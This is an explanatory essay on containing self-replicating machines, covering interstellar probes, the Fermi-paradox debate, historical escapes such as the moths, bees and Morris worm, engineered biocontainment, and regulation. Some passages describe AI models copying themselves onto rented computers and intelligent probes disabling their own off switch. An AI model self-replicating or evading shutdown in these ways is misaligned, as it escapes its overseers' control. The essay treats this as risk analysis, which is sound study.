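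The signal delay between Earth and Mars rules out directing each step of the copying from Earth, but it hardly affects a command to stop. If a machine takes a year to copy itself, a 25-minute delay makes no difference, and neither do the two weeks or so when the Sun blocks radio contact. The lack of repair crews is more serious. If the stop signal failed because a copying error had removed the receiver, people on Earth could do nothing for up to three years. Settlers on Mars could act sooner, unless they depended on the machines for air.

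Controlling the machines by withholding scarce materials would work less well on asteroids than on the Moon. Ellery and Eiben wanted to withhold salt, nickel and cobalt from machines on the Moon. But Ellery expects asteroids to supply metallic nickel and cobalt, and carbon-rich ones to supply salts too. A microchip from Earth would still be hard to replace. The machines could also scatter over many thousands of asteroids, and destroying them would take a separate mission to each one. Solar-powered machines would copy themselves more slowly there, however, because sunlight in the main belt is only about a seventh as strong as at the Earth.

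### Could the machines come back?

A self-replicating rover would have to reach 2.4 kilometres a second to leave the Moon and 5 to leave Mars. It would need a rocket, a fuel plant and a launch program, and without a heat shield it would burn up in the Earth's atmosphere. Ellery and Muscatello's machines might have much of this equipment, because they are meant to be able to build the astronauts' rocket home. A machine could leave a small asteroid at less than walking pace, and a solar sail like those of Dyson's ice carriers could slowly take it to the Earth.

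Microscopic machines might also reach Earth inside rocks that impacts throw off the Moon or Mars. Such rocks have landed here before, and a tough enough replicator might survive the trip. But people are more likely to bring a machine back. A returning crew could carry one as cargo or by accident, and someone could radio its plans to Earth in minutes.

Sending von Neumann probes into space might not contain them, because they have to be able to travel. In a letter published in March 1982 in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of readers' letters in Physics Today, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford warned that a probe might become deranged and return to destroy life on its home planet. He thought a wise society would keep any such machines within a few hundred parsecs (roughly a thousand light years) of home.

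### Control across light years

A stop signal can always catch probes that travel at a tenth of the speed of light. If the owners send it 900 years after the launch, it reaches the leading probes within another 100 years. But the owners first have to know that something is wrong. News of a fault 1,000 light years away takes 1,000 years to reach them, and their reply takes another 1,000.

Whether that is too late depends on how fast the machines copy themselves. Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022), an article on a website about interstellar flight, describes a probe that Freitas designed in 1980 to make one copy every 500 years. The number of probes could double four times before the reply came. Ellery expects copying to take a few years at most. At five years a copy, there would be time for 400 doublings, which would need far more material than any star system has.

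One reader of the article suggested that the probes should replicate only when they receive a signal from the people who launched them. This is safer than a stop signal, because the probes would stop copying themselves if their owners lost interest or died out. But the owners would still have to send each permission long before they could know how the probe receiving it had changed.

A copy counter limits how far the probes can go but doesn't usefully limit how many there are. If stars are five light years apart and each generation travels to the next star, probes need 200 generations to cover Benford's thousand light years. But a counter that allows 200 generations would also allow probes that stopped travelling to double 200 times in one star system.

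Ellery argues that 24 generations are enough to fill the Galaxy if each probe makes two offspring per generation. He calculates a total of 424 billion probes. (Tripling 24 times gives 282 billion, but that is still more than the Galaxy's stars, which number about 100 billion.) But in 24 hops of five light years, the probes would get only 120 light years from home, a region with about 29,000 stars at the density he gives. To cross the Galaxy's 100,000 light years in 24 generations, they would have to average more than 4,000 light years a hop. With five-light-year hops, they would need up to 20,000 generations, which weakens his argument that there would be too few generations for predators to evolve.

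His other safeguards also conflict with the mission. He would make the control program read-only so that the probe can't learn, but he writes in the same paper that adapting to unfamiliar star systems requires learning or evolution. He also counts the ability to upload new designs to the probes as an advantage, but an upload could change the safeguards too. In *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, an editorial published the same year, Ellery accepts that runaway copying calls for several layers of protection "that have yet to be explored".

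### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler used self-replicating probes to argue that humanity is alone. A civilisation would need to build only a few, since their descendants would explore the rest of the Galaxy at no further cost. Tipler estimated that this would take 300 million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so if anyone had ever launched such probes, one should be here. Tipler saw none, so he concluded that no other civilisation had launched them.

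His conclusion doesn't depend on his exact numbers, which varied. In his reply to the letters in Physics Today, he assumed a payload of about 1,000 tons, a speed of 30 kilometres a second and a cost of 3 to 30 billion dollars. At that speed a probe would take a billion years to cross the Galaxy. Crossing it in 300 million years would require about 100 kilometres a second. Later he considered probes that travel at 90 per cent of the speed of light and take a century to copy themselves. According to The Independent, he calculated that these would explore the Galaxy in 3 million years. They would spend about 95 per cent of that time making copies.

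Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that no prudent civilisation would build the probes, because a mutation might turn them against their makers, or remove the limit on copying and let them convert the whole Galaxy into more probes. According to an article on Centauri Dreams, Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate of copying than Tipler did, and at that rate the probes would already have consumed a huge share of the Galaxy's raw materials.

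Their alarm about unlimited copying is understandable. The Galaxy's ordinary matter weighs roughly 2 × 10^38 tonnes, and a 1,000-tonne probe and its copies would need only about 117 doublings to match it. Even if each copy took 500 years to make, those doublings would take less than 60,000 years, so the probes' travel time would become the limit. Most of the matter is hydrogen and helium inside stars, where no probe could mine it, but planets and asteroids would be easier to mine.

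The argument's weak point is that it requires every civilisation to be prudent. Forgan objects that civilisations aren't unified, and that with advanced enough technology a few people could launch illegal probes. A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that humans built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons despite the obvious danger. However, nuclear weapons gave their owners an advantage within a few years, while a probe might return nothing for millennia.

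That delay might discourage builders more than the danger does. The radio astronomer Frank Drake, another of the letter writers, doubted that anyone would pay for results 100,000 years away. A probe fast enough to report within about a century would need at least 10^22 joules, which he compared to a hundred years of American energy production. Tipler answered that nuclear explosions could propel it much more cheaply, and that the cost would fall as the economy grew.

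Tipler accepted that mutation was a danger, but he thought engineers could ensure that any mutated copy would never function. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, by Keith Wiley, supports him with a comparison to cancer. Filling the Galaxy takes about 100 billion copies, one per star, while the cells of a human body divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime. Wiley concludes that even without better engineering, the risk of a runaway anywhere in the Galaxy should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

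The comparison with human cells leaves out how errors accumulate. Most human cells come from a line of no more than about 60 divisions. If probes travel only short distances before copying themselves, one on the far side of the Galaxy could have up to 20,000 ancestors, each of which might have passed on a fault. A tumour also dies with its patient, whereas faulty probes could keep spreading.

Wiley also argues that an advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a human and would recognise dangerous offspring. If we can't imagine a group of wise human explorers becoming a cancer, he says, we shouldn't expect it of the probes. But a machine like that would have all the abilities the NASA team thought it would need to disable its own off switch. Wise explorers might also stop taking orders from home after thousands of years away.

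Sagan and Newman make a good case that a careful civilisation shouldn't launch such machines, but a much weaker case that nobody ever would. On Tipler's side, Wiley estimates that there should be between 100 and 100 billion alien probes in the solar system now, but this assumes that at least 100,000 societies have existed in the Galaxy, which is the point in dispute.

### Probes that eat probes

Perhaps civilisations launched probes and something stopped them. In another of the letters in Physics Today, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj argued that the machines would sooner or later stop recognising their own kind and cannibalise each other, because a finished machine is a richer source of material than rock. Forgan tested a version of this idea with two equations for each star:

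dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP + arrivals − departures

dP/dt = gRP − mP + arrivals − departures

R is the number of prey, P is the number of predators and K is the most prey the star system can support. The prey multiply at a rate b, and d measures how quickly predators destroy them. The predators multiply at a rate that depends on g and the number of prey, and they die at a rate m.

With no travel between stars, the prey population settles at m/g however fast the prey copy themselves, because faster copying only feeds more predators. To cut the 1,000 survivors in Forgan's single-star example to 10, the predators would have to last 100 times as long or be 100 times as good at turning prey into offspring. If K is smaller than m/g, the predators starve and the prey fill the available room. The prey survive in either case.

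Forgan placed his 500 connected stars in a ring around the centre of the Galaxy. When conditions were the same at every star, the predator and prey populations rose and fell over about 9 million years and gradually settled. When very few probes travelled between stars, this took 200 to 400 million years, but the final totals were similar. When the prey's growth rate varied from star to star, the totals kept oscillating. Enough prey survived each time for Forgan to reject predation as an explanation for the missing probes.

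The model assumes that raw material never runs out, which favors the prey, and that the prey never fight back, which favors the predators. It also assumes that the stars don't move, and all its rates are guesses. Its equations let a population recover after shrinking to a tiny fraction of one machine, when a real population would be extinct. Chen and colleagues mention this problem, although their own model differs mainly in letting the predators eat rock too.

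Chen and colleagues also warn against a tempting safeguard, a "kill" code that stops a probe from gathering material once it no longer recognises its own kind. If recognition and gathering were linked, one mutation might alter both and produce a predator that eats only the original probes. They would keep the two functions separate, so that any mutants continue to multiply by consuming rock. That suits their aim of spreading the probes, but for anyone trying to contain them, such mutants are worse than the predators.

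### What the missing probes can tell us

A single quiet probe could easily go unnoticed in the solar system. Cameras have mapped the Moon in enough detail to show objects half a metre across. Ellery reports that the images show no alien artefacts, but nobody has explored the Moon's lava tubes. Seeing human-sized objects on about 10,000 carbon-rich asteroids would take images several times sharper. The physicist Gregory Matloff says in Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* that people have examined two of the roughly 100 million objects in the Kuiper Belt.

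Sagan and Newman's remark that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence applies well to a quiet probe but badly to a runaway one, which would have left pits, waste and missing asteroids. Freitas, whom Centauri Dreams quotes, made a similar distinction in 1983. He thought the observations could rule out only civilisations with "rapacious, cancer-like, exploitative, highly-observable technology".

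An intact solar system is weak evidence about how often replicators escape, because nobody would be here to notice if one had consumed the Earth a billion years ago. Other star systems and galaxies are better evidence, since people could still be here to see damage there. Ellery knows of no sign of engineering on that scale.

But the observations don't show that containment works, because nobody knows how many civilisations have built replicators. An undamaged Galaxy would be very encouraging if a thousand had, but it would be no evidence about the safeguards if none had. Even if probes were built and then stopped, they might have done so because their safeguards worked or because copying errors ruined them, as Kowald suggests.

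### Harm where the machines arrive

A runaway kept away from Earth would still do damage elsewhere. Nobody has found life on Mars, but microbes could survive underground, and planetary protection rules are meant to keep spacecraft from contaminating them. A seed could carry microbes from Earth. Furnaces would sterilise most of the parts it made from Martian rock, but the microbes might breed in a warm, wet chemical plant and infect each new copy.

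The digging could do as much harm, because machines that need water would go to the ice, which is also one of the best places to look for life. Covering Mars would take about 13 billion of NASA's factories, or 34 doublings from a single factory, but any evidence of life could be destroyed much sooner. Dyson's shower of ice meteors would change the whole planet even if every machine worked as intended.

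On the Moon, the harm would mostly be to the landscape. After twenty doublings, NASA's factories would cover about 12,000 square kilometres. A patch that size would be about 120 kilometres across, close to the smallest feature the naked eye can make out on the Moon. After ten more doublings, they would cover nearly a third of the surface. Everyone on Earth would see the factories, whether or not they had agreed to the project.

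The 1980 NASA study also raised the question of who owns the matter in another star system. Any inhabitants would have an obvious claim to it, but the matter in an empty system might be important to later forms of life. In his letter to Physics Today, Benford worried that machines could use up the industrial materials and condemn those later forms of life to a low level of development. The senders might not be able to tell from home whether a system was inhabited, so the probe would have to determine this on arrival. Its makers would learn the result years after it had started digging.

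## What do organisms and computer programs show about containing replicators?

Nobody has built a replicating factory that could survive outside, so nobody can study how one behaves after an escape. But people have lost control of insects and self-replicating computer programs, and some of those escapes are well documented. Biologists have also tested a safeguard much like those proposed for machines, on far more replicators than any engineer could build.

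### The moths of Medford

In the 1860s Étienne Léopold Trouvelot, a French amateur entomologist living in Medford, Massachusetts, hoped to start an American silk industry. According to the North Carolina Department of Agriculture's *Spongy Moth History*, he was trying to crossbreed native caterpillars with the European spongy moth, then called the gypsy moth. He raised the caterpillars in cages on the trees in his backyard. In 1868 or 1869 some escaped, apparently when a storm overturned the cages.

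Trouvelot saw the danger and warned other entomologists. *Gypsy Moth* (Coleman, Haavik and colleagues, 2020) reports that nobody acted until 1890, when Massachusetts began an unsuccessful campaign to eradicate the moths. By then the caterpillars had been stripping trees in Trouvelot's neighbourhood for about a decade, according to the USDA Forest Service.

The spongy moth has one generation a year, which is also the copying time the NASA team assumed for its lunar factory. Even with such a slow replicator, the response in Medford was delayed for more than twenty years, although people knew from the start what had escaped and where. A single factory that doubled every year from 1869 to 1890 would have become about 2 million. The delay is understandable, because for most of that time the moths were a local nuisance hardly worth a state's money. A runaway factory might look just as minor for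 its first few years.

The moths spread slowly. The females have wings but can't fly, and young caterpillars drift on silk threads, usually for less than a mile. They travel farther when people move firewood, furniture or vehicles with eggs on them. A federal quarantine has restricted such movements since 1912, and the moth still occupies only about a third of the American forest that would suit it. Eradication failed, but containment has partly worked and still continues. Coleman and colleagues estimate that slowing the spread has cost more than $7 million a year since 2000, in addition to the $282 million that governments spent on suppressing outbreaks between 1980 and 2020. Over the past century the caterpillars have stripped leaves from more than 95 million acres.

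The campaign also tested the NASA team's idea of releasing predators. Officials imported flies, wasps and beetles with little research into what else they might attack. At least ten species settled, but several eat many kinds of prey and did little to control the moth. Two diseases, a virus and a fungus, do much more to end outbreaks. The virus probably arrived by accident with the imported insects. The fungus is of unknown origin and was first seen killing large numbers of American moths in 1989. Neither disease has eliminated the moth, and outbreaks return every 8 to 12 years, much as the prey survive and recover in Forgan's model of probes that eat probes.

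New Zealand acted at a much earlier stage. In 2003 a trap in Hamilton caught one live spongy moth, and the government sprayed the city from the air that October. The moth never became established, though it might not have done so even without the spraying. Eradicating a few insects in one city is a far smaller job than the one Massachusetts took on in 1890.

### Bees that were meant to thrive

In 1956 the Brazilian geneticist Warwick Kerr brought honeybee queens from Africa to a research station in the state of São Paulo. European honeybees did badly in the tropics, and the government and local beekeepers wanted a bee that would make more honey there. *Engaging indigenous and academic knowledge on bees in the Amazon* (Athayde, Stepp and Ballester, 2016) gives the number of queens as 36, while *Warwick Kerr Answers*, Bradbear's interview with Kerr, gives 63, so somebody probably swapped the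 digits.

The hives had queen excluders, screens with gaps wide enough for worker bees but too narrow for a queen. A swarm can't found a lasting colony without a queen, so the screens kept the hives from reproducing without stopping the workers. In October 1957 a local beekeeper removed the screens, reportedly because they were getting in the workers' way. Twenty-six of the 29 queens remaining in the experiment then left with small swarms.

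The screens were a sensible safeguard on paper, but they were removed by someone who could see their drawbacks and apparently didn't know their purpose. Wear and evolution played no part in the failure. Every hive also relied on the same kind of screen, so one person could defeat nearly all of them. Three screens on each hive would hardly have helped, because he would presumably have removed all three.

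The bees' descendants spread at 300 to 500 kilometres a year (Calfee, Agra and colleagues, 2020, *Selection and hybridization shaped the rapid spread of African honey bee ancestry*). They reached Texas in 1990 and California by 1995. They bred faster than European bees, swarmed more often and interbred with the colonies they met. Attempts to stop them mostly failed. In 1987, Mexican teams with American funding set out baited hives to trap and eradicate the swarms. The entomologist Roger Morse, who was studying the bees in Mexico at the time, recalls in *Killer Bees* that a great many swarms flew over the traps. Some government employees killed the swarms they caught, but others used them to stock their own hives.

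Winter seems to have stopped the bees from spreading further, which people had failed to do. Calfee and colleagues sequenced the DNA of more than 300 bees in California and Argentina and measured how African ancestry declines with distance from the equator. The midpoint of the decline was at 32.7 degrees north and 32.3 degrees south, although the northern bees had travelled more than five times as far to get there. This is good evidence that a replicator's needs can contain it more reliably than a control programme. But the bees had occupied most of the warm parts of two continents before they reached that barrier. Kerr had also chosen them because they did well in a warm climate, just as the owners of a Mars seed would choose a machine that did well on local rock.

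The bees defend their nests fiercely and have killed perhaps a thousand people. But Morse wrote in 1991 that Brazil was producing more honey than ever, and that its industry depended on the bees. He traced the name "killer bees" to Brazil's military government, which publicised stinging incidents, including some caused by wasps, to discredit Kerr for criticising it. Kerr told Bradbear that it would "definitely" have been better if no honeybees of any race had come to the Americas, because Brazil could then have exported the honey of its native stingless bees. If an escaped replicator is useful to some people and harmful to others, they may never agree to remove it.

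### A copying limit with an exception

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the Internet. He wanted to show how poor network security was, and he meant the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing. Too many copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm, so he built in a limit on the number of copies.

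*United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, explains how the limit worked. The worm checked whether a target computer already had a copy, and normally copied itself only if the computer answered no. But Morris realised that other programmers could protect their computers by making them always answer yes, so he had the worm copy itself every seventh time it got that answer. He expected the extra copies to do no harm, because people typically shut their computers down every week or two, which would kill the worm.

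Suppose the worm has already reached every computer it can, so that the answer is always yes. If each copy makes q checks before its computer next shuts down, it leaves behind

q / 7

new copies on average. The number of copies falls if q is less than 7 and grows exponentially if q is more. Seven checks in a week or two is no more than one a day, and a program can easily make that many in a minute. The exception let through only one copy in seven, which sounds like a mostly effective limit, but all it did was slow the growth. A copy counter in a machine would have the same problem if it failed to stop a fixed share of copyings.

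Morris put in the exception because a limit that always worked would have given other people a way to stop the worm. In the NASA team's terms, he was trying to make it harder to unplug. He had a reason to want the worm to survive, and he didn't need to make it intelligent to do this.

Spafford estimates in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that the worm affected 3,000 to 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers on the Internet. Some had so many copies running that they stopped working. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late. Other people's instructions were delayed because some sites had disconnected to avoid infection. Both problems support the NASA team's proposal to send the off signal on a special channel, which the runaway machines would ideally be unable to block.

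Programmers eradicated the Morris worm within days, whereas Massachusetts has been trying to eradicate the gypsy moth since 1890. A group at Berkeley worked out temporary countermeasures less than 12 hours after the worm was discovered, and corrections for all the flaws it used were available by the following evening. It helped that the worm ran on only two makes of computer, that each copy sat on a machine whose owner wanted it gone, and that switching off the machine removed it. Cleaning up cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site. The court sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

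Gregory Benford, who later warned that interstellar probes might become deranged, worked at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California around 1970. Spafford reports that Benford noticed bad code copying itself between the laboratory's computers, wrote some similar programs himself and found that they spread surprisingly easily.

People now worry that AI models might copy themselves by working out the steps instead of following a fixed routine. Evaluations in 2025 found that leading models could do many of the separate tasks involved, but couldn't reliably do all of them in the real world. Models have improved a great deal since, so those results probably understate what current ones can do. A self-copying model needs computers and money to rent them, but it doesn't need mines or furnaces because an existing industry makes the hardware, which removes most of the closure problem. Because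 the model depends on rented computers, the companies that own them can cut it off if they notice it. Taylor and Dorin, in *The Next Evolution*, consider malicious or runaway software the most pressing near-term risk from replicators.

### Bacteria that need an artificial ingredient

A built-in dependence is harder to remove than a screen on a hive. Biologists used to create one by deleting a gene that a bacterium needs to make a nutrient, so that it would starve outside the laboratory. But soil, food and other bacteria contain most natural nutrients, so an escaped bacterium might survive. In early 2015 two teams published a stronger version in *Nature*, one led by Daniel Mandell and George Church at Harvard and the other by Alexis Rovner and Farren Isaacs at Yale. They made the gut bacterium *E. coli* depend on an amino acid that doesn't occur in nature, the same idea as vitamin dependence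 in a machine.

Genes consist of three-letter words. Most of these words stand for one of the 20 ordinary amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and three mark the end of a protein. Researchers had already replaced all 321 uses of one end marker in *E. coli* with another, which left a spare word. Both teams made the spare word stand for an artificial amino acid and put that word into genes the bacterium can't live without. The cell can make working proteins from these genes only if its food contains the artificial amino acid. Otherwise the proteins come out unfinished or misshapen, and the cell can't grow.

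The Harvard team used a computer to redesign essential enzymes around a bulky artificial amino acid, so that any natural one would leave a hole in the enzyme's core. The team grew about a trillion cells of its best strains without the artificial amino acid, and none had escaped after two weeks. The Yale team put the spare codon, which codes for an artificial amino acid, into 22 essential genes and isolated 60 dependent strains. The best strain needed the amino acid in three different proteins. None of about 100 billion of its cells escaped, either in a week on solid food or in 20 days in liquid. The US National Institutes of Health had recommended fewer than one escape per 100 million cells in its guidelines.

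Strains with a single altered gene sometimes escaped, so the extra dependences were important. But a single mutation could restore all three proteins at once if it made the cell read the spare word as an ordinary amino acid. The Yale team grew billions of cells, found mutations of this kind in those that escaped, and deleted the spare copies of genes in which they could occur. This is direct evidence for the worry that copy counters could fail together, and the team's method shows how to deal with it.

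Engineers couldn't test large machines this way. When a test produces no failures in n tries, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence), so a trillion cells without an escape puts the rate below about 3 in a trillion. The copy counter for a million lunar factories would need a failure rate of about one in 100 million. To demonstrate that by testing whole factories, engineers would have to watch 300 million copyings without a failure, hundreds of times as many as the project itself would involve. They could test the counter separately, but that would miss faults caused by the rest of the machine.

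A trillion is a small number of bacteria. An industrial tank of 100,000 litres can hold about 10^18, so an escape rate of 3 in a trillion would allow 3 million escapees from one tank. The real number might well be zero, but the 2015 tests couldn't establish that.

Later experiments have mostly been encouraging. In 2021 Aditya Kunjapur and colleagues reported growing one of the Harvard strains for 100 days while gradually reducing its supply of the artificial amino acid. No cells escaped, but the bacteria evolved to grow normally on a tenth of the amount. If a machine changed in a similar way, rationing an ingredient would restrain it less. In 2024 Stefan Hoffmann and Yizhi Cai made yeast depend on the hormone estradiol, and fewer than one in 100 million cells escaped. But sewage contains estradiol, so this yeast might find it in some places outside the laboratory.

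Safeguards can also fail outside because of conditions that laboratory tests leave out. In 2023 Akos Nyerges and colleagues showed that some viruses from the environment could infect bacteria with a rewritten genetic code. Biologists had hoped such bacteria would be immune, because a virus depends on its host to read its genes, but these viruses brought the missing parts of the reading machinery with them. The team then changed the code further to block these viruses, and made the bacteria depend on an artificial amino acid. Wild microbes can also pass genes to an escaped cell, and populations outside can be far larger and last far longer than those in a flask. For these reasons, escape rates are probably higher in the open than in the laboratory.

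### How good is the comparison?

Freitas and Merkle find humanity's record with replicators reassuring. People have kept horses, crops and yeast for thousands of years, and engineered bacteria have made human insulin commercially since 1982. They think humanity has successfully balanced the risks and rewards, and see "every reason to expect this success to continue". They also expect every defence against harmful organisms to have a mechanical equivalent that works at least as well.

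They are right that copying alone doesn't make something uncontrollable. A herd of dairy cows is a population of replicators, and farmers decide how many calves to keep. But the Black Death was also caused by a replicator, and Trouvelot and Kerr were both managing replicators when they lost them. The better-managed examples are mostly organisms that live in fenced fields or tanks and do poorly without people. A seed that can sustain itself on local materials on Mars would be more like Kerr's bees than like a cow.

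Most escaped organisms, however, never establish themselves in the wild, and moths and bees are famous because they spread so far. The ecologist Mark Williamson proposed a rough rule that about one in ten species introduced into the wild establishes itself, and one in ten of those becomes a pest. Later studies found higher rates for some groups, especially mammals and birds, but failure is still common. It should be even more common for machines, if anything, because unlike machines, every introduced species descends from ancestors that survived in the wild somewhere.

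Taylor and Dorin see this difference in ancestry as a danger. They argue that the damage done by invasive species might look trivial compared with what evolving machines could do, because even the worst invasive species shares its basic biochemistry with the life around it. The machines would be "alien species in the very strongest sense", and might take the matter, energy and space that living things need.

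Machines share no biochemistry with living things, so no natural enemy such as a virus or fungus would end an outbreak of steel rovers, and people would have to build whatever attacked them. Biologists have a similar worry about mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems and predators might fail to recognise. But the same difference would deprive the machines of food. Spongy moths can eat the leaves of hundreds of kinds of trees and shrubs because they can digest the molecules in them. The bees found flowers and mates, and the worm found thousands of computers that could run it unchanged. Their surroundings already supplied nearly everything these replicators needed, whereas a rover in a Massachusetts forest would have to make its own steel.

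Escaped machines would also be more alike than escaped animals. Calfee and colleagues found that the bees kept most of their genetic diversity as they spread, which gave natural selection plenty of variation to act on. Machines with error-corrected instructions would have almost no variation, so a method that disabled one should disable nearly all the others. Programmers could stop the worm so quickly largely because its copies were so alike, which is a good reason for engineers to keep the machines identical.

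## What rules govern building or releasing a replicator?

No country appears to have a law specifically for self-replicating machines. The closest existing rules cover engineered bacteria, and most people who have proposed rules for machines started from those.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to another's. Some planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments, and researchers seem to have complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how the work could resume.

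They agreed that the precautions should match the danger. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this principle into guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed suite with airlocks. Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria, and many required a strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. One early strain that met this limit needed nutrients it was unlikely to find in the human gut. The guidelines prohibited a few things outright, including the release of engineered organisms into the environment.

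The NIH guidelines applied only to institutions that took NIH money, and the penalty for breaking them was losing that money. Private companies could ignore them, but privately funded researchers kept submitting their plans for review, according to *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006). NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, as experiments accumulated without causing harm, and later allowed some releases.

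In *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* (2025), adapted from a 2009 talk, Lewis suggests holding a conference like Asilomar when self-replicating nanotechnology is imminent. Waiting until then makes sense because the biologists at Asilomar already had the technique and had stopped using it, which gave them a strong reason to agree on rules quickly. Engineers can't build replicators yet, so they would give up nothing by signing an agreement today, and signing would be little evidence that they would keep to it later.

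### The Foresight Guidelines

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a weekend workshop in Monterey, California, to draft guidelines for developing molecular replicators, which nobody had yet built. The participants included Drexler, Merkle, the law professor Glenn Reynolds and Neil Jacobstein, who led most of the later revisions. Freitas reviewed a draft. Bill Joy, who had just called for giving up such research, also suggested changes, including that developers should have to carry insurance. The organisers published a version for open review in 2000.

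As Freitas and Merkle describe them, the Guidelines have three parts:

- General principles. These would leave most products unrestricted but control access to the technology that makes them, and hold people legally liable for misuse and accidents.
- Development principles. The most important is that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Others discourage evolution and ask for designs that limit the number of copies and make them traceable.
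- Design guidelines. These recommend particular safeguards, such as encrypted blueprints, broadcast control, vitamin dependence and records of every copying.

The Guidelines have no inspectors or penalties. Their drafters hoped that insurers would give discounts to companies that complied, and that companies that refused would find it harder to get patents, technology and customers. Insurance could work well for an ordinary-sized laboratory accident, but it couldn't do much about grey goo because no insurer could pay for the damage.

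Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas, became the Guidelines' first corporate supporter in June 2000, a modest success since Merkle and Freitas both worked there. The company's president wanted funding agencies, including military ones, to require a pledge to follow the Guidelines, which would have given them roughly the force of the NIH rules. Jacobstein admits that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult". By 2006 he had rewritten the Guidelines as scorecards for researchers, companies and governments to rate their own compliance from 0 to 5.

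Dyson thought the Guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", but added that people could relax them later, as they had with recombinant DNA. Starting with strict rules is sensible for a replicator because tightening them after an escape may be useless. But NIH could relax its rules because scientists had done thousands of experiments under them, whereas a ban on testing replicators outdoors would keep people from learning how they behave there.

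The rule on natural environments would cause more trouble on Mars. Martian ground is natural and uncontrolled, so the rule, read literally, forbids the machine that people want to send. The Guidelines were meant for molecular machines and don't cover a 100-tonne factory, but anyone adapting them for space would have to rewrite their central rule, perhaps by naming the environments in which a machine may copy itself.

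### What Congress asked for

The Guidelines came closest to affecting the law in 2003, when the US Congress was preparing a bill to fund nanotechnology. Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who sat on Zyvex's board, testified to the House Science Committee and then advised on amendments. In May, the House passed a version asking the National Academy of Sciences to assess the need for standards on subjects including self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release into natural environments, encryption, and defensive technologies.

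The final act included a question about "molecular self-assembly", the way some molecules arrange themselves into larger structures. The next subsection kept a shortened version of the House list, including self-replicating machines and their release. Freitas and Merkle overlook that subsection when they complain that the act covered only self-assembly. They are right that the self-assembly question was much weaker. Chemists had already demonstrated self-assembly, and Reynolds compared the request to studying whether computer chips are feasible.

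The National Research Council, which does studies for the Academy, reported in 2006 that self-assembly was feasible for making simple materials and devices. It interpreted the question broadly and also considered Drexler's proposed factories. It doubted that their performance could be predicted, so it recommended funding experiments to test the theory. The report's discussion of responsible development focused on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. The report didn't lead to any rules for replicators.

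Some general laws would apply to a replicator on Earth, but the European Union's rules on genetically modified organisms would not cover one made of steel. They require official consent before anyone releases such an organism, and the 2001 directive defines an organism as "any biological entity capable of replication or of transferring genetic material". An older rule of English law may be more useful. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, a case from the 1860s about a reservoir that flooded a mine, the judges held that someone who keeps on their land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the damage if it does. Later courts have narrowed the rule, but an escaped replicator would fit it well. The rule would give the owner a reason to be careful, though a claim for damages comes only after the escape.

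### Space law and machines without microbes

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds all the main spacefaring countries. It makes each country responsible for its companies' activities in space as well as its own missions, and requires it to authorise and continuously supervise what those companies do there. An American company therefore couldn't lawfully land a seed on Mars without the US government's permission.

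How the law would treat the copies is less clear. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching country must pay for damage its "space objects" cause on Earth even if it was not at fault, but it must pay for damage elsewhere only if it was at fault. A lawyer could argue that a factory built on Mars from Martian rock is not a space object because nobody launched it. The Outer Space Treaty's rule on responsibility is harder to avoid because it covers a country's activities in space, and running a field of factories is an activity no matter what built them.

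Continuous supervision is possible on the Moon and, with some delay, on Mars, but not for a von Neumann probe whose reports take centuries to arrive. Read strictly, the treaty therefore seems to forbid launching such a probe, although its drafters presumably never considered the question.

The treaty also tells countries to avoid "harmful contamination" of the Moon and other bodies, and to prevent material brought back from space from harming the Earth's environment. It doesn't define contamination. In practice, space agencies follow the planetary protection policy of COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, which revised it in 2024. The policy isn't law, but it is the accepted standard for meeting this part of the treaty. It sorts missions into five categories:

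| Category | Typical missions | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Some kinds of asteroid | None |
| II | The Moon, Venus, comets | Documentation, including lists of organic materials for some lunar landings |
| III | Flights past or around Mars, Europa or Enceladus | Clean assembly and a low chance of accidental impact |
| IV | Landings on those bodies | Limits on the number of microbes aboard |
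| V | Return to Earth | Strict containment if the material could contain life |

An ordinary Mars lander is allowed to carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. Engineers estimate the number by swabbing the spacecraft before launch, so they would miss any microbes that later bred in a seed's chemical plant and spread to its copies. The policy partly addresses this risk with stricter rules for places where microbes from Earth could reproduce, including places that a spacecraft makes habitable with its own heat, such as by melting ice.

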